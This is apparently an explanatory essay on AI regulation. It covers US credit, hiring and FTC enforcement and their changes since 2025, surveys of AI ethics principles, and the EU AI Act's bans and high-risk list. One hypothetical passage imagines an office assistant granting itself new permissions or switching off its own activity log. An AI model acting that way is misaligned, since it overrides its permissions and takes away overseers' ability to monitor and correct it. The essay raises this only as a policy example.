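In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated that the duty to give accurate reasons for refusing credit also covers lenders that use AI. Some lenders were using models so complex that they could not tell which factors had led to a refusal. The CFPB said they could not lawfully use such a model if it kept them from giving accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own method was no defense. If the age of an applicant's car counted heavily, the lender must disclose that, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying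 a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

On May 12, 2025, the Bureau withdrew this circular along with dozens of other documents, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) counts 67 and notes that the Bureau did not question any of their conclusions. The Bureau withdrew them mainly because its new policy was to avoid issuing guidance. The duty comes from the statute and from Regulation B, the rules that implement it, so a lender in December 2026 must still give specific reasons, though lenders no longer have an official statement that complexity is no excuse.

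### Hiring

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can violate this law without intending to discriminate. The power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Both requirements excluded many more Black workers than white ones, and neither had much to do with performing the work. The Court ruled them unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact.

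In 1978, four federal agencies turned the ruling into the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for comparing how often different groups pass a test. If a résumé filter accepts 60 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. Because that is below the guidelines' four-fifths threshold, the agencies would usually treat it as evidence of disparate impact. The employer would then have to show that the filter is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the worker can win by identifying an equally effective method with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

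The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, issued guidance in 2023 on how disparate impact applies to hiring software. That year, in its first settlement over such software, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000. According to the EEOC, the company had programmed its system to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered this by applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only as the younger person. The case concerned deliberate age discrimination, which another statute forbids, so it did not test how disparate impact applies to an algorithm that no one meant to be biased.

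### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has authority across industries, with exceptions for some businesses, such as banks. Section 5 of its founding act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

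Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, told users it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default for most users and that the company had used their photos to train face-recognition models. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the models as well as the photos, so that it could not erase the data and still benefit from it. Five commissioners from both parties voted for the settlement. In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent.

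The FTC went further in its December 2023 case against Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy and had used poor-quality images. Over five days, more than 130 stores received over 900 alerts for the same person. Employees followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl, and false matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance and agreed to delete the images and any models built from them.

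Settlements like these bind only the companies that sign them, and no court ruled on whether careless face recognition is an unfair practice. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, before its ban expired. In December 2025 the FTC canceled a 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, citing the administration's AI policy. But it has not abandoned Section 5, and has since questioned makers of companion chatbots and sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI.

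### Different ideas of harm

| Regime | Harm it guards against | Who suffers it | When officials step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | A defective product | Patients | Before sale |
| Road safety | A defective product | People on the road | After crashes |
| Bank models | Wrong estimates | The bank itself | During supervision |
| Credit refusals | Hidden or discriminatory reasons | Loan applicants | After a refusal |
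| Hiring | Unfair treatment | Job applicants | After a complaint |
| FTC | Deception or unfair injury | Consumers | After the practice begins |

Because of these differences, agencies can judge the same algorithm differently. Suppose a bank's lending model predicts repayment well but turns down more women than men, because it marks down applicants who have taken time out of work. The bank's supervisors, who look for losses, may find nothing wrong with it. The bank meets its duty to give reasons by telling each rejected woman that a gap in her employment counted against her. Only an official concerned with unequal results would ask the bank to justify using the gap. If the model were very inaccurate for men and women alike, the supervisors would object, but the discrimination lawyers would probably have no case.

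Two of the five theories described earlier, misuse of dangerous capabilities and loss of human control, have no regime of their own here.

### Disparate impact since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. The EEOC had already taken down its AI hiring guidance, leaving what National Law Review describes as a page of broken links and a YouTube video. In September the agency announced that it would end its disparate-impact investigations, according to a letter to its chair from Bobby Scott, a Democratic congressman.

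On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch, made the legal argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. It concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they punish unequal results without regard to intent, and so push employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits. In its view, disparate impact should serve only to "smoke out" deliberate discrimination, and employers should have to show only a rational business purpose for a test or filter. Former EEOC leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long treated the two halves of Title VII as compatible, and that the office relied on an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

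In July the government's personnel office, OPM, removed the guidelines from its hiring rules. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the EEOC's part of the guidelines, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC also voted 2 to 1 in July to propose ending the yearly reports on the race and sex of companies' workforces, which it had collected since 1966, under 10 administrations (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*).

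Lending rules changed faster. Regulation B had long contained its own "effects test", but on April 22, 2026, the CFPB deleted it and declared that the credit law does not recognize disparate impact. The Bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). In May, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued to overturn the rule, Consumer Finance Monitor reports. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test their models for bias. The rule took effect on July 21.

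Workers can still sue over disparate impact in hiring, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and the office's opinion does not bind courts. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge let such a claim proceed in 2024 against a company whose software screens applicants for many employers. But the EEOC's withdrawal matters because individual workers rarely have the data to show how a filter treats thousands of other people.

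The *Griggs* rule once had very broad support. The decision was unanimous, and President Nixon had appointed the chief justice who wrote it. Congress passed the 1991 amendments by 93 to 5 in the Senate and 381 to 38 in the House. People could support the rule for different reasons. Some saw it as a way to catch employers who hide their motives, while others thought a pointless barrier was wrong whatever the motive.

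In *Griggs* it was easy to hold both views, because Duke Power introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect. With hiring software, the two views can lead to different results. A model trained on past hiring may disadvantage a group although nobody intended it to, and may predict job performance a little better than chance. Someone looking for hidden motives would probably let it pass, while someone who objects to needless barriers would want to see whether another model did as well with less harm. The Justice Department has now adopted the hidden-motives view for the whole executive branch, which decides how federal officials treat the new cases.

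### Which rules survived

Whether a rule was in guidance, a regulation or a statute explains much of what happened to it. The CFPB and the EEOC dropped their guidance without a vote in Congress, and the CFPB took about five months to remove the effects test from a regulation. The duty to give reasons for refusing credit remains because it is in a statute. Disparate impact in hiring is also in a statute and still holds in court, although the EEOC now opposes it.

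The reasons behind a rule also seem to matter. Congress required lenders to explain refusals because it expected this to discourage discrimination, help applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit, and improve competition among lenders. An official who rejects disparate impact can still accept all of these reasons. Crash reports and device clearances have similarly broad support, and device makers want FDA clearance because they cannot sell without it. The effects test had fewer reasons to support it, since it depended on the idea that unequal results can be wrong in themselves or are at least good evidence of wrongdoing.

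One change of government across a handful of regimes is weak evidence, and earlier changes did much less damage. SR 11-7 lasted through the elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. This change may have done more damage partly because the president has more control over agencies that Congress meant to be independent. A rule that depends on a bipartisan commission is less secure when one president can replace its members. Trump removed Democratic commissioners from both the EEOC and the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case brought by one of the FTC commissioners, the Supreme Court confirmed the president's power to remove certain officials without cause. An EEOC commissioner then dropped her own lawsuit, according to *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* in Today's General Counsel.

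### Expertise, gaps and uneven powers

The sectoral approach has strengths. FDA reviewers could judge the retina software like any other diagnostic test, by how many sick and healthy patients it classified correctly. The duties are enforceable, and agencies enforced them against Cruise and iTutorGroup. Because agencies rarely had to define AI, their rules did not go out of date when the technology changed. A lender must explain a refusal whether the decision came from a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network. The bank supervisors gave up some of that advantage in 2026 when they excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance. The guidance now covers a statistical forecast but not a chatbot that advises the same bank's loan officers, although the supervisors expect banks to choose suitable controls for the chatbot.

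The agencies' powers differ widely. The FDA can keep a product off the market until its maker has provided enough evidence, while NHTSA usually has to wait for crashes before it can act. The EEOC cannot write binding rules about what counts as discrimination under Title VII, which is one reason its guidelines were so vulnerable. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering money for consumers in court. WW paid a $1.5 million penalty only because a separate law protecting children's data allowed it.

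The gap in coverage is widest for general-purpose models. A hospital company might use one language model to summarize patients' records, sort job applications and answer questions about bills. The FDA might have authority over the first use, if the software goes as far as recommending a diagnosis, and the EEOC over the second. Each would examine only what the hospital company or its supplier did with the model. Of the agencies described here, only the FTC has clear authority over the company that trained the model, and only if that company has deceived consumers or treated them unfairly.

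## 2016 to 2021: AI principles multiply, and agreement on policies is proposed instead

While US agencies were applying old statutes to algorithms, companies, governments and nonprofits were writing general principles for AI. Google, IBM, Sony, the leaders of the G7, an international federation of unions and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence all published lists of them. These principles were voluntary and, unlike the agencies' rules, usually covered AI in every sector.

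### What 84 documents agreed on

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) asked whether the many AI guidelines amounted to a global agreement. No database listed the documents, so the three ETH Zurich researchers began with four web pages that collected links to AI guidelines. They then ran six Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", checked up to 200 results for each, and followed up the references in what they found. They kept documents that came from an institution, concerned AI and expressed a moral preference for some course of action. By April 23, 2019, they had 84, of which 88% dated from after 2016. One researcher labeled the relevant passages, and two then grouped the 1,180 labels that concerned ethics under eleven principles.

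Transparency, the most common principle, appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (doing no harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six principles, including beneficence, trust and solidarity, each appeared in fewer than half.

The survey also found that documents sharing a principle differed on what it required, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. On transparency, some called for developers to disclose source code, and others for them to disclose a system's limitations or the investments behind it. Data protection offices and nonprofits were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Few documents defined responsibility, and different ones assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Companies tended to say that AI should benefit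 their customers, while one document said it should benefit "all sentient creatures". Principles could also conflict. Collecting larger and more varied data might make a system less biased, but it is hard to do while giving people more control over their personal data.

Some of the apparent agreement comes from how the survey counted. It put security, safety, precaution and bodily integrity under non-maleficence, so a document about hackers and a document about discrimination could both add to the total of 60. The sample was also lopsided. The United States and Britain produced more than a third of the documents, and no African or South American country produced one on its own. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) repeated the exercise with a larger sample of 200 documents, but a longer list of principles doesn't show that the people who wrote them would decide a case the same way. In Sunstein's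 terms, these were agreements on abstractions that left their application open.

### Why principles worked better in medicine

Many of the lists resembled the four principles of medical ethics that Beauchamp and Childress had developed from the Belmont Report. For example, the European Commission's expert group on AI proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that principles had helped medicine because of four conditions that AI development lacks.

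Doctors share a common aim, the health of the patient, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and those who work for private companies owe this kind of duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history, and the American Medical Association has revised the code of ethics it first wrote in 1847 as scandals and new treatments exposed its faults. AI developers come from many fields and have no shared idea of what a good developer does.

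The other two reasons concern what happens after people adopt a principle. Medicine has ethics committees, professional boards and hospital policies that turn principles into working rules. Clinicians seldom cite the principles themselves and more often rely on precedents from similar cases, which is close to what Jonsen and Toulmin recommended. AI development has no proven method for putting principles into practice and few penalties for violating them. A negligent doctor can lose their license, but a programmer generally doesn't need one, and a professional society can do little more than expel a member. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, one of the largest such societies, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students.

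Mittelstadt considers the objection that hospitals and drug companies also need money. Mittelstadt replies that they work under strict regulations that protect patients, and that AI did not yet have a comparable framework. Principles might therefore work better if legislators set duties and penalties, and Mittelstadt accepts that a principled approach would count as a success if it led to such a framework.

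A deeper problem would remain even then, because concepts such as fairness and dignity are what philosophers call essentially contested, meaning that people can sincerely and reasonably interpret them in conflicting ways. A lender and a civil rights group might both sign a statement that AI should be fair, and find out only when someone builds a lending model that they disagree about whether it may turn down more women than men. Mittelstadt warns against celebrating a consensus on principles that hides "deep political and normative disagreement". People who accept a principle still need separate reasons to accept each rule derived from it. Meanwhile, a company that signs such a statement improves its reputation at no cost and gives legislators a reason to hold off on regulation.

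Among other remedies, Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as face recognition for the police, and studying AI products one by one to build up precedents. Studying products this way would bring AI ethics closer to casuistry. But people can build up precedents only if they can agree about cases, and the experts on AI risk were divided.

### Near-term and long-term concerns

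Stix and Maas wrote about that division in 2021. Stix had seen principles being drafted as coordinator of the European Commission's expert group. The paper describes a "fuzzy split" between people who work on the harms AI is causing now, such as bias and surveillance, and people who worry about much more capable systems that could threaten the welfare or even the survival of whole societies.

Stix and Maas trace the split between researchers focused on present-day AI and those focused on future AI partly to different attitudes to uncertainty. For example, one researcher might see the failures of present-day systems as a small preview of losing control over future ones, while another thinks nobody can extrapolate that far. Researchers also disagree about whether today's problems will have lasting effects and whether rules written now will still be relevant once the technology has changed.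 Stix and Maas think people often exaggerate these differences, and that neglecting present problems can leave a society more vulnerable to the dangers of advanced AI later.

The split has lasted, at least among researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on AI safety and AI ethics, which roughly match the long-term and near-term sides respectively. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers by how they treat the other field. About 95% did not engage with it in any depth, 32 attacked it and 59 tried to connect the two. Many of the 95% are technical papers that had little occasion to discuss the other field, so the figure is better evidence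 of distance than of hostility. Both fields also worry about misleading benchmarks and weak governance, which supports Stix and Maas's view that they share practical concerns.

### Agreeing on policies and setting theory aside

Stix and Maas proposed that the two sides cooperate through incompletely theorized agreements, supporting the same policy for different reasons. They recommended this when a shared practical problem is urgent and the theoretical dispute looks intractable, either because nobody expects to settle it soon or because there isn't time to argue it through. They believed AI policy met both conditions, though they acknowledged that others might disagree. They argued that AI policy was new and still flexible but would harden as interests formed around it. Politicians who saw experts quarreling might treat them as rival lobbies, and people who see AI as an arms race might get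 their way instead.

They support the case for cooperation with three comparisons. In nanotechnology, a public dispute in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of the field, and its researchers missed a chance to influence policy together. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met with lawyers at Asilomar and set shared standards for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Their openness increased public interest and gave policymakers a firmer basis for discussion. In the 1950s and 1960s, a network of technical and social scientists opposed ballistic missile defenses. They agreed on concrete policy goals, kept in touch with Soviet scientists and persuaded American officials, which contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

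These examples are better evidence that groups can cooperate than that they can do so by setting theory aside. Opponents of missile defense succeeded partly because they shared a new theory of how nuclear deterrence works and taught it to officials. Their treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Stix and Maas mention only briefly, is a closer precedent, because its drafters agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

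Stix and Maas suggested four areas where the two sides might agree on AI policy:

- Publication of research that others could misuse. One side worries about criminals and disinformation, and the other about the open development of very advanced systems.
- Military AI. Activists and lawyers from both sides were already working together on international rules.
- Public debate. Disinformation harms people now, and a society that cannot establish basic facts will also handle later dangers badly.
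- Freedom from manipulation. Hidden influence and surveillance violate people's autonomy today. In the long run, one generation might use such tools to impose its values permanently on those that follow.

The paper explains why both sides would care about each area, but it mostly doesn't propose specific rules. It does not say how long a laboratory should hold back a risky model, or which weapons governments should forbid. People who agree that military AI needs regulation may still disagree about every weapon. The alliances that have formed around US state laws since 2023 are a better test of agreement on policies, because they have had to settle on the text of a bill.

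### The limits they conceded

Stix and Maas saw the danger of vagueness. They contrast a real policy, a certification scheme with named safety tests, with the statement that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". A carelessly drafted agreement can be as vague as that statement. The parties would then have given up debating their principles without getting a policy in return, which Stix and Maas call the worst of both worlds.

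They also describe these agreements as a stopgap. Two groups that settle quickly on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer another. They think people need to return to the underlying questions over longer periods. An expiry date, like the one in California's toy ban, is one way to make them do so.

Their remaining concern is that such agreements could prove "brittle" if AI or its effects change a great deal. The parties never work out exactly where their agreement ends, so a new question can break it without warning. A made-up example shows how. Suppose a civil rights group, whose theory of AI harm is unfair treatment, and a safety group, whose theory is loss of human control, consider four uses of AI:

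| Use | Civil rights group's reason | Safety group's reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects job applicants | Someone must be able to correct a biased rejection | Employers should not hand over decisions they cannot follow | Both: a person approves each rejection |
| Software stops welfare payments | A family cut off by mistake needs a hearing | An error could reach thousands of families before anyone stopped it | Both: a person approves each stoppage |
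| A drone selects targets | It may mistake civilians of one ethnic group for fighters | Its operators may be unable to call it off | Both: a person approves each strike |
| A general-purpose assistant does office work on its own | It may treat people unfairly | People may be unable to stop it | Split: release it after bias tests, or hold it back until people can reliably stop it |

In the first three cases, the two groups can support the same low-level rule, that a person must approve each decision. That person can correct unfair treatment and stop the machine, so the groups don't have to say which matters more. They could apply the rule to dozens of similar products without discovering that they understand it differently.

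The assistant takes thousands of small steps a day as it writes code, answers email and updates records. Nobody can approve them all, so the groups have to decide which steps need approval. The civil rights group would choose those that affect someone's job, benefits or rights. The safety group would choose those that are hard to undo or that weaken oversight, such as the assistant giving itself new permissions or switching off its own activity log. They might put both lists into one law. But suppose testers find no bias in the assistant and cannot establish whether people could reliably stop it. The civil rights group would then have little reason to delay the release, while the safety group's main objection would still stand, so the agreement would break down without either group changing its mind.

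The three earlier agreements would still be in force, but they might achieve less. A manager could ask the assistant to screen applicants and then click through 500 rejections an hour. A person would have approved each rejection, as the law requires, but no applicant would have had a real review, and no one would be able to notice if the assistant went wrong. The law would be harder to evade if it specified the purpose of the approval. The two groups would have to discuss the reasons they had agreed to leave aside in order to add that purpose to the law.

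## 2018 to 2024: the EU writes one law around a list of uses

The European Union also began with principles. In 2018 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members came mostly from universities, companies and nonprofits. The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 derived seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and transparency, from the four principles that Mittelstadt compared with those of medical ethics. These requirements were voluntary, but the EU later adopted a binding law, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). One of its recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law) refers to the guidelines, but the legislators organized most of the law around a list of uses, which they bargained over entry by entry.

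### From guidelines to a law

In a white paper of February 2020, the Commission suggested treating an AI system as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky. Hospital software that helped diagnose patients would count, for example, but software that scheduled their appointments would not. Companies in every sector hire people, so the Commission made hiring an exception. It dropped the test in the Act it proposed on April 21, 2021, and instead listed the uses it considered high-risk.

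The Council, where national governments vote, adopted its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023, according to European Sources Online. The Council removed police software for detecting deepfakes from the list and added systems that set prices for life and health insurance. Parliament wanted to add the recommendation algorithms of the largest social networks. The final list includes the insurance systems but not the algorithms. Parliament also wanted to stop the police from using live face recognition in public. Governments wanted to keep it for serious crimes, and the two sides settled on a ban with exceptions. The number of banned practices grew from four to eight.

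Parliament and the Council reached a deal on December 9, 2023. It also covered general-purpose models, because these have no single use to list. Parliament approved the law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force on August 1.

### Banned practices and high-risk systems

Article 5 contains the eight bans, which AGORA's archived copy of the law, *EU AI Act* (2024), reproduces in full. They prohibit AI that manipulates people or exploits their age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause significant harm. Nobody may use AI to give people a "social score" that leads to unjustified treatment, or to predict that someone will commit a crime from their personality alone. Companies may not scrape faces from the internet to build recognition databases, or infer people's race, politics or sexual orientation from their bodies. They may not use AI to read emotions at work or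 in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The last ban covers live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people and trafficking victims, preventing an imminent threat to life, and finding suspects in serious crimes. For these uses, police need approval from a judge or an independent authority, but in an emergency they may start first and request approval within 24 hours.

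An AI system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. The first is that it is a product covered by Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. Annex I covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, elevators and toys. For cars, aircraft and some other products in the annex, the Act's requirements don't apply directly, and the EU is to add them to the laws for those products.

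The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas:

| Area | Example of a listed use | Aim that best explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people from recordings of their faces | Fundamental rights |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the supply of water or gas | Safety |
| Education | Grading exams | Fundamental rights |
| Employment | Screening job applicants | Fundamental rights |
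| Essential services | Deciding on welfare benefits, ranking emergency calls | Both |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence | Fundamental rights |
| Migration and borders | Assessing asylum applications | Fundamental rights |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges to interpret the law | Fundamental rights |

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm. The system must meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or only prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, decides whether the exemption applies. In the law as passed in 2024, the provider must write down its reasons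 and register the system.

### One hiring tool, from classification to market

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study by a German initiative that promotes AI in companies, describes a hiring tool used at HAPPYCAR, a website for comparing rental cars. Applicants for customer service jobs record a one-minute video about why they want to work there. Software from a company called Retorio analyzes the video and produces a profile of each applicant's personality and style of communication.

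The provider would first check the bans. Profiling personality traits is different from reading emotions, so the tool could probably pass. If it also rated how happy or nervous applicants looked, it would fall under the ban on reading emotions at work, which the Commission also applies to recruitment. Annex I doesn't apply because the tool isn't part of a regulated product. But Annex III lists systems for evaluating job candidates, so the tool is high-risk, and it can't use the exemption because it profiles people. A simpler program that only converted résumés to a standard format might qualify for the exemption.

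The provider then has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15. It must identify the risks to applicants and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk "acceptable". Its training data must represent the people who will apply, and it must check for biases, such as lower scores for people with foreign accents. If it can't find these biases any other way, it may collect sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, for that purpose alone. It must write technical documentation, make the software keep logs, and give employers instructions that state how accurate the software is. Someone at HAPPYCAR must be able to understand the scores, overrule them and stop the system, and the design should help that person avoid trusting the system too much.

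The Act sets no figure for how accurate or unbiased the tool has to be. American officials could at least start from the four-fifths rule. The EU leaves the details to harmonized standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The engineers and company representatives on the standards committees therefore have to work out much of what "appropriate" accuracy means. This is the same kind of bargain as in Sunstein's example of laws that call for "feasible" rules.

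The provider of a hiring tool checks its own work, without needing an outside inspector's approval. It signs a declaration, adds the CE mark used on products such as toys, and registers the tool in an EU database. It can then sell the tool in every member state. HAPPYCAR must tell applicants that it uses the system, and rejected applicants can ask for an explanation of the system's part in the decision. Parliament also won a requirement that some users of high-risk systems assess the effect on fundamental rights, which *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) treats as a partial remedy for the Commission's weak proposal. That requirement applies mainly to public bodies, banks and insurers, so it would not cover a rental-car website. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

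### Two aims that nobody ranked

The Act is horizontal in form, since the same definitions and requirements apply to a system that assesses asylum seekers and one that controls a gas valve. But its main duties depend on the lists. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment* observes that the legislators limited the Act largely to a closed list of cases. Most AI systems outside that list face only the bans and, for chatbots and some others, a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. In *The AI Act Primarily Regulates High-Risk AI Systems*, the law firm Bird & Bird counts 30 articles on high-risk systems, six on general-purpose models and one on banned practices.

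The entries share two general aims, protecting people's health and safety and protecting their fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. These aims were never ranked, much as the National Commission left its three principles unranked. The legislators also wanted a single European market, in which a company would face one set of rules instead of 27. People could therefore support the same entry for different reasons. One member of Parliament could vote for the rules on hiring software to prevent discrimination, and another because separate national rules would cost exporters more.

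A ranking matters when the aims conflict. Suppose a bus company wants to use cameras to detect anger in its drivers. Article 5 bans software that reads emotions at work but allows it for safety reasons, so the legislators put safety first here. The company then wants to use the cameras on its mechanics, because angry people make mistakes with brakes, and later on its office staff, because a few of them have had fights. Someone who supported the exception to prevent crashes may accept the cameras for mechanics but not for office staff, while someone who accepted it reluctantly, as a limit on privacy, may reject both. Neither the words "safety reasons" nor the Act's general aims settle the matter.

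### Whether the risk criteria are a theory of harm

Some scholars see more of a system in the Act, which would mean it has a theory of AI harm after all. They read the list as the result of measuring how much risk each use poses and regulating it accordingly. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a pyramid in which a system sits higher the more it threatens a fundamental right, and notes that the Commission must use the same approach when it adds to the list.

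The most developed version of this reading comes from Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The obvious way to combine them is to multiply the two for each possible harm and add up the results:

Expected risk = P(E₁) × s(E₁) + P(E₂) × s(E₂) + …

Here P is the probability of each harmful event E, and s is its severity. The formula doesn't match what the legislators did. Suppose one system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a harm of severity 1,000, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a harm of severity 1. Both have an expected risk of 0.1. But the EU bans live face recognition by the police because of how severely it interferes with people's rights, without first asking how often it goes wrong.

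Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act is "severity-first". Legislators pick out the uses that could do severe harm, and probability becomes relevant later, for example when a provider claims the exemption in Article 6(3). They also see two rounds of balancing. Legislators first weigh the harm a system could do to people's rights against its purpose, which explains why software that reads emotions is legal for medical reasons. They then weigh the remaining risk against the burden regulation would place on companies and officials.

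This is a good description of how the legislators seem to have reasoned, but applying it requires a theory of harm that can compare the severity of a breach of privacy with that of a broken leg. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk, from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its later guidelines. They suggest ranking harms without giving them numbers, based partly on how courts have weighed one right against another and which uses the legislators put in Annex III. This ranking would come from decided cases, which is how Jonsen and Toulmin thought people arrive at principles.

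They also warn that vague terms invite "risk hacking". A company might estimate probability only from harms it has already observed. If it collects little data, it observes no harm and estimates the risk as zero. A company can also get a lower figure by measuring risk per conversation instead of per year. A chatbot that seems safe in any one conversation may be almost certain to hurt somebody over a year of millions of conversations.

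Article 7 offers better evidence for a theory. It lets the Commission add a use to Annex III if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least equal to that of the systems already there. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, including:

- how widely people use the system, and how far it acts on its own
- harm it has already caused, and how many people it could affect
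- whether those people depend on the result and cannot opt out
- whether they are in a weaker position than the organization using it
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome
- the benefits of the system, and the protection that other laws already give

The criteria about dependence, power and reversibility suggest a general view that AI is most dangerous when an institution uses it on people who can't refuse or undo the result. This view fits hiring, welfare, asylum and policing well. It explains the entry on water and gas less well, and it doesn't explain why the list includes life insurance but not car insurance, which many people also can't do without. The Act also doesn't weight the criteria, so if a use scored badly on power but well on reversibility, the Commission would have to decide which matters more.

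The criteria mostly guide comparison. An official who wants to add a use has to find listed systems that resemble it and show that the new use is at least as risky. The FDA's 510(k) route and Sunstein's account of judges comparing cases have a similar structure, but the EU's legislators wrote down the relevant features in advance, which makes the comparison less arbitrary than Arras feared. In Sunstein's terms, the legislators agreed on mid-level principles as well as particular cases, and left open the theory behind the principles.

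Article 7 lets the Commission add uses only within the eight areas agreed in the original bargain. The Commission couldn't add companion chatbots for adults, however high they scored on the criteria, because none of the areas covers friendship. Adding them would require a new law.

### Whether people agree on how the list applies

A list of uses is supposed to be easier to apply than a principle. Several studies have tested this by trying to classify real systems, beginning while the Act was still a draft. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) worked with lawyers and computer scientists to apply the 2021 proposal to a database of German AI products. They estimated that the Act would regulate about 30% of the products, but they often could not tell whether a provision applied.

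appliedAI classified 106 systems from a public library of examples, covering ten business functions such as marketing, production and human resources. It also relied mainly on the 2021 proposal:

| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly banned | 1 | 1% |

The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15%. These proportions are weak evidence about AI in general, because the examples came from one library, but the reasons for the unclear cases are more useful. Human resources systems were mostly easy to classify, and nine of the ten were high-risk. Much of the difficulty came from the term "safety component". Software that predicts when a machine will need repair might count as one, even though it isn't inside the machine. A safety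 system with a backup might not count, if the backup would prevent any harm. The team expected companies to choose the high-risk category when in doubt, but found that EU officials tended to put most of the unclear systems in the lower one.

The final text settled some of these questions and added the exemption in Article 6(3), which the older studies could not take into account. The largest study since then, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), covers 628 German startups and 2,451 uses of AI. It could not classify 69 of the startups. Of the other 559, it rated 25.4% high-risk and 48.3% low-risk, and found that 26.3% had only transparency duties, such as telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot.

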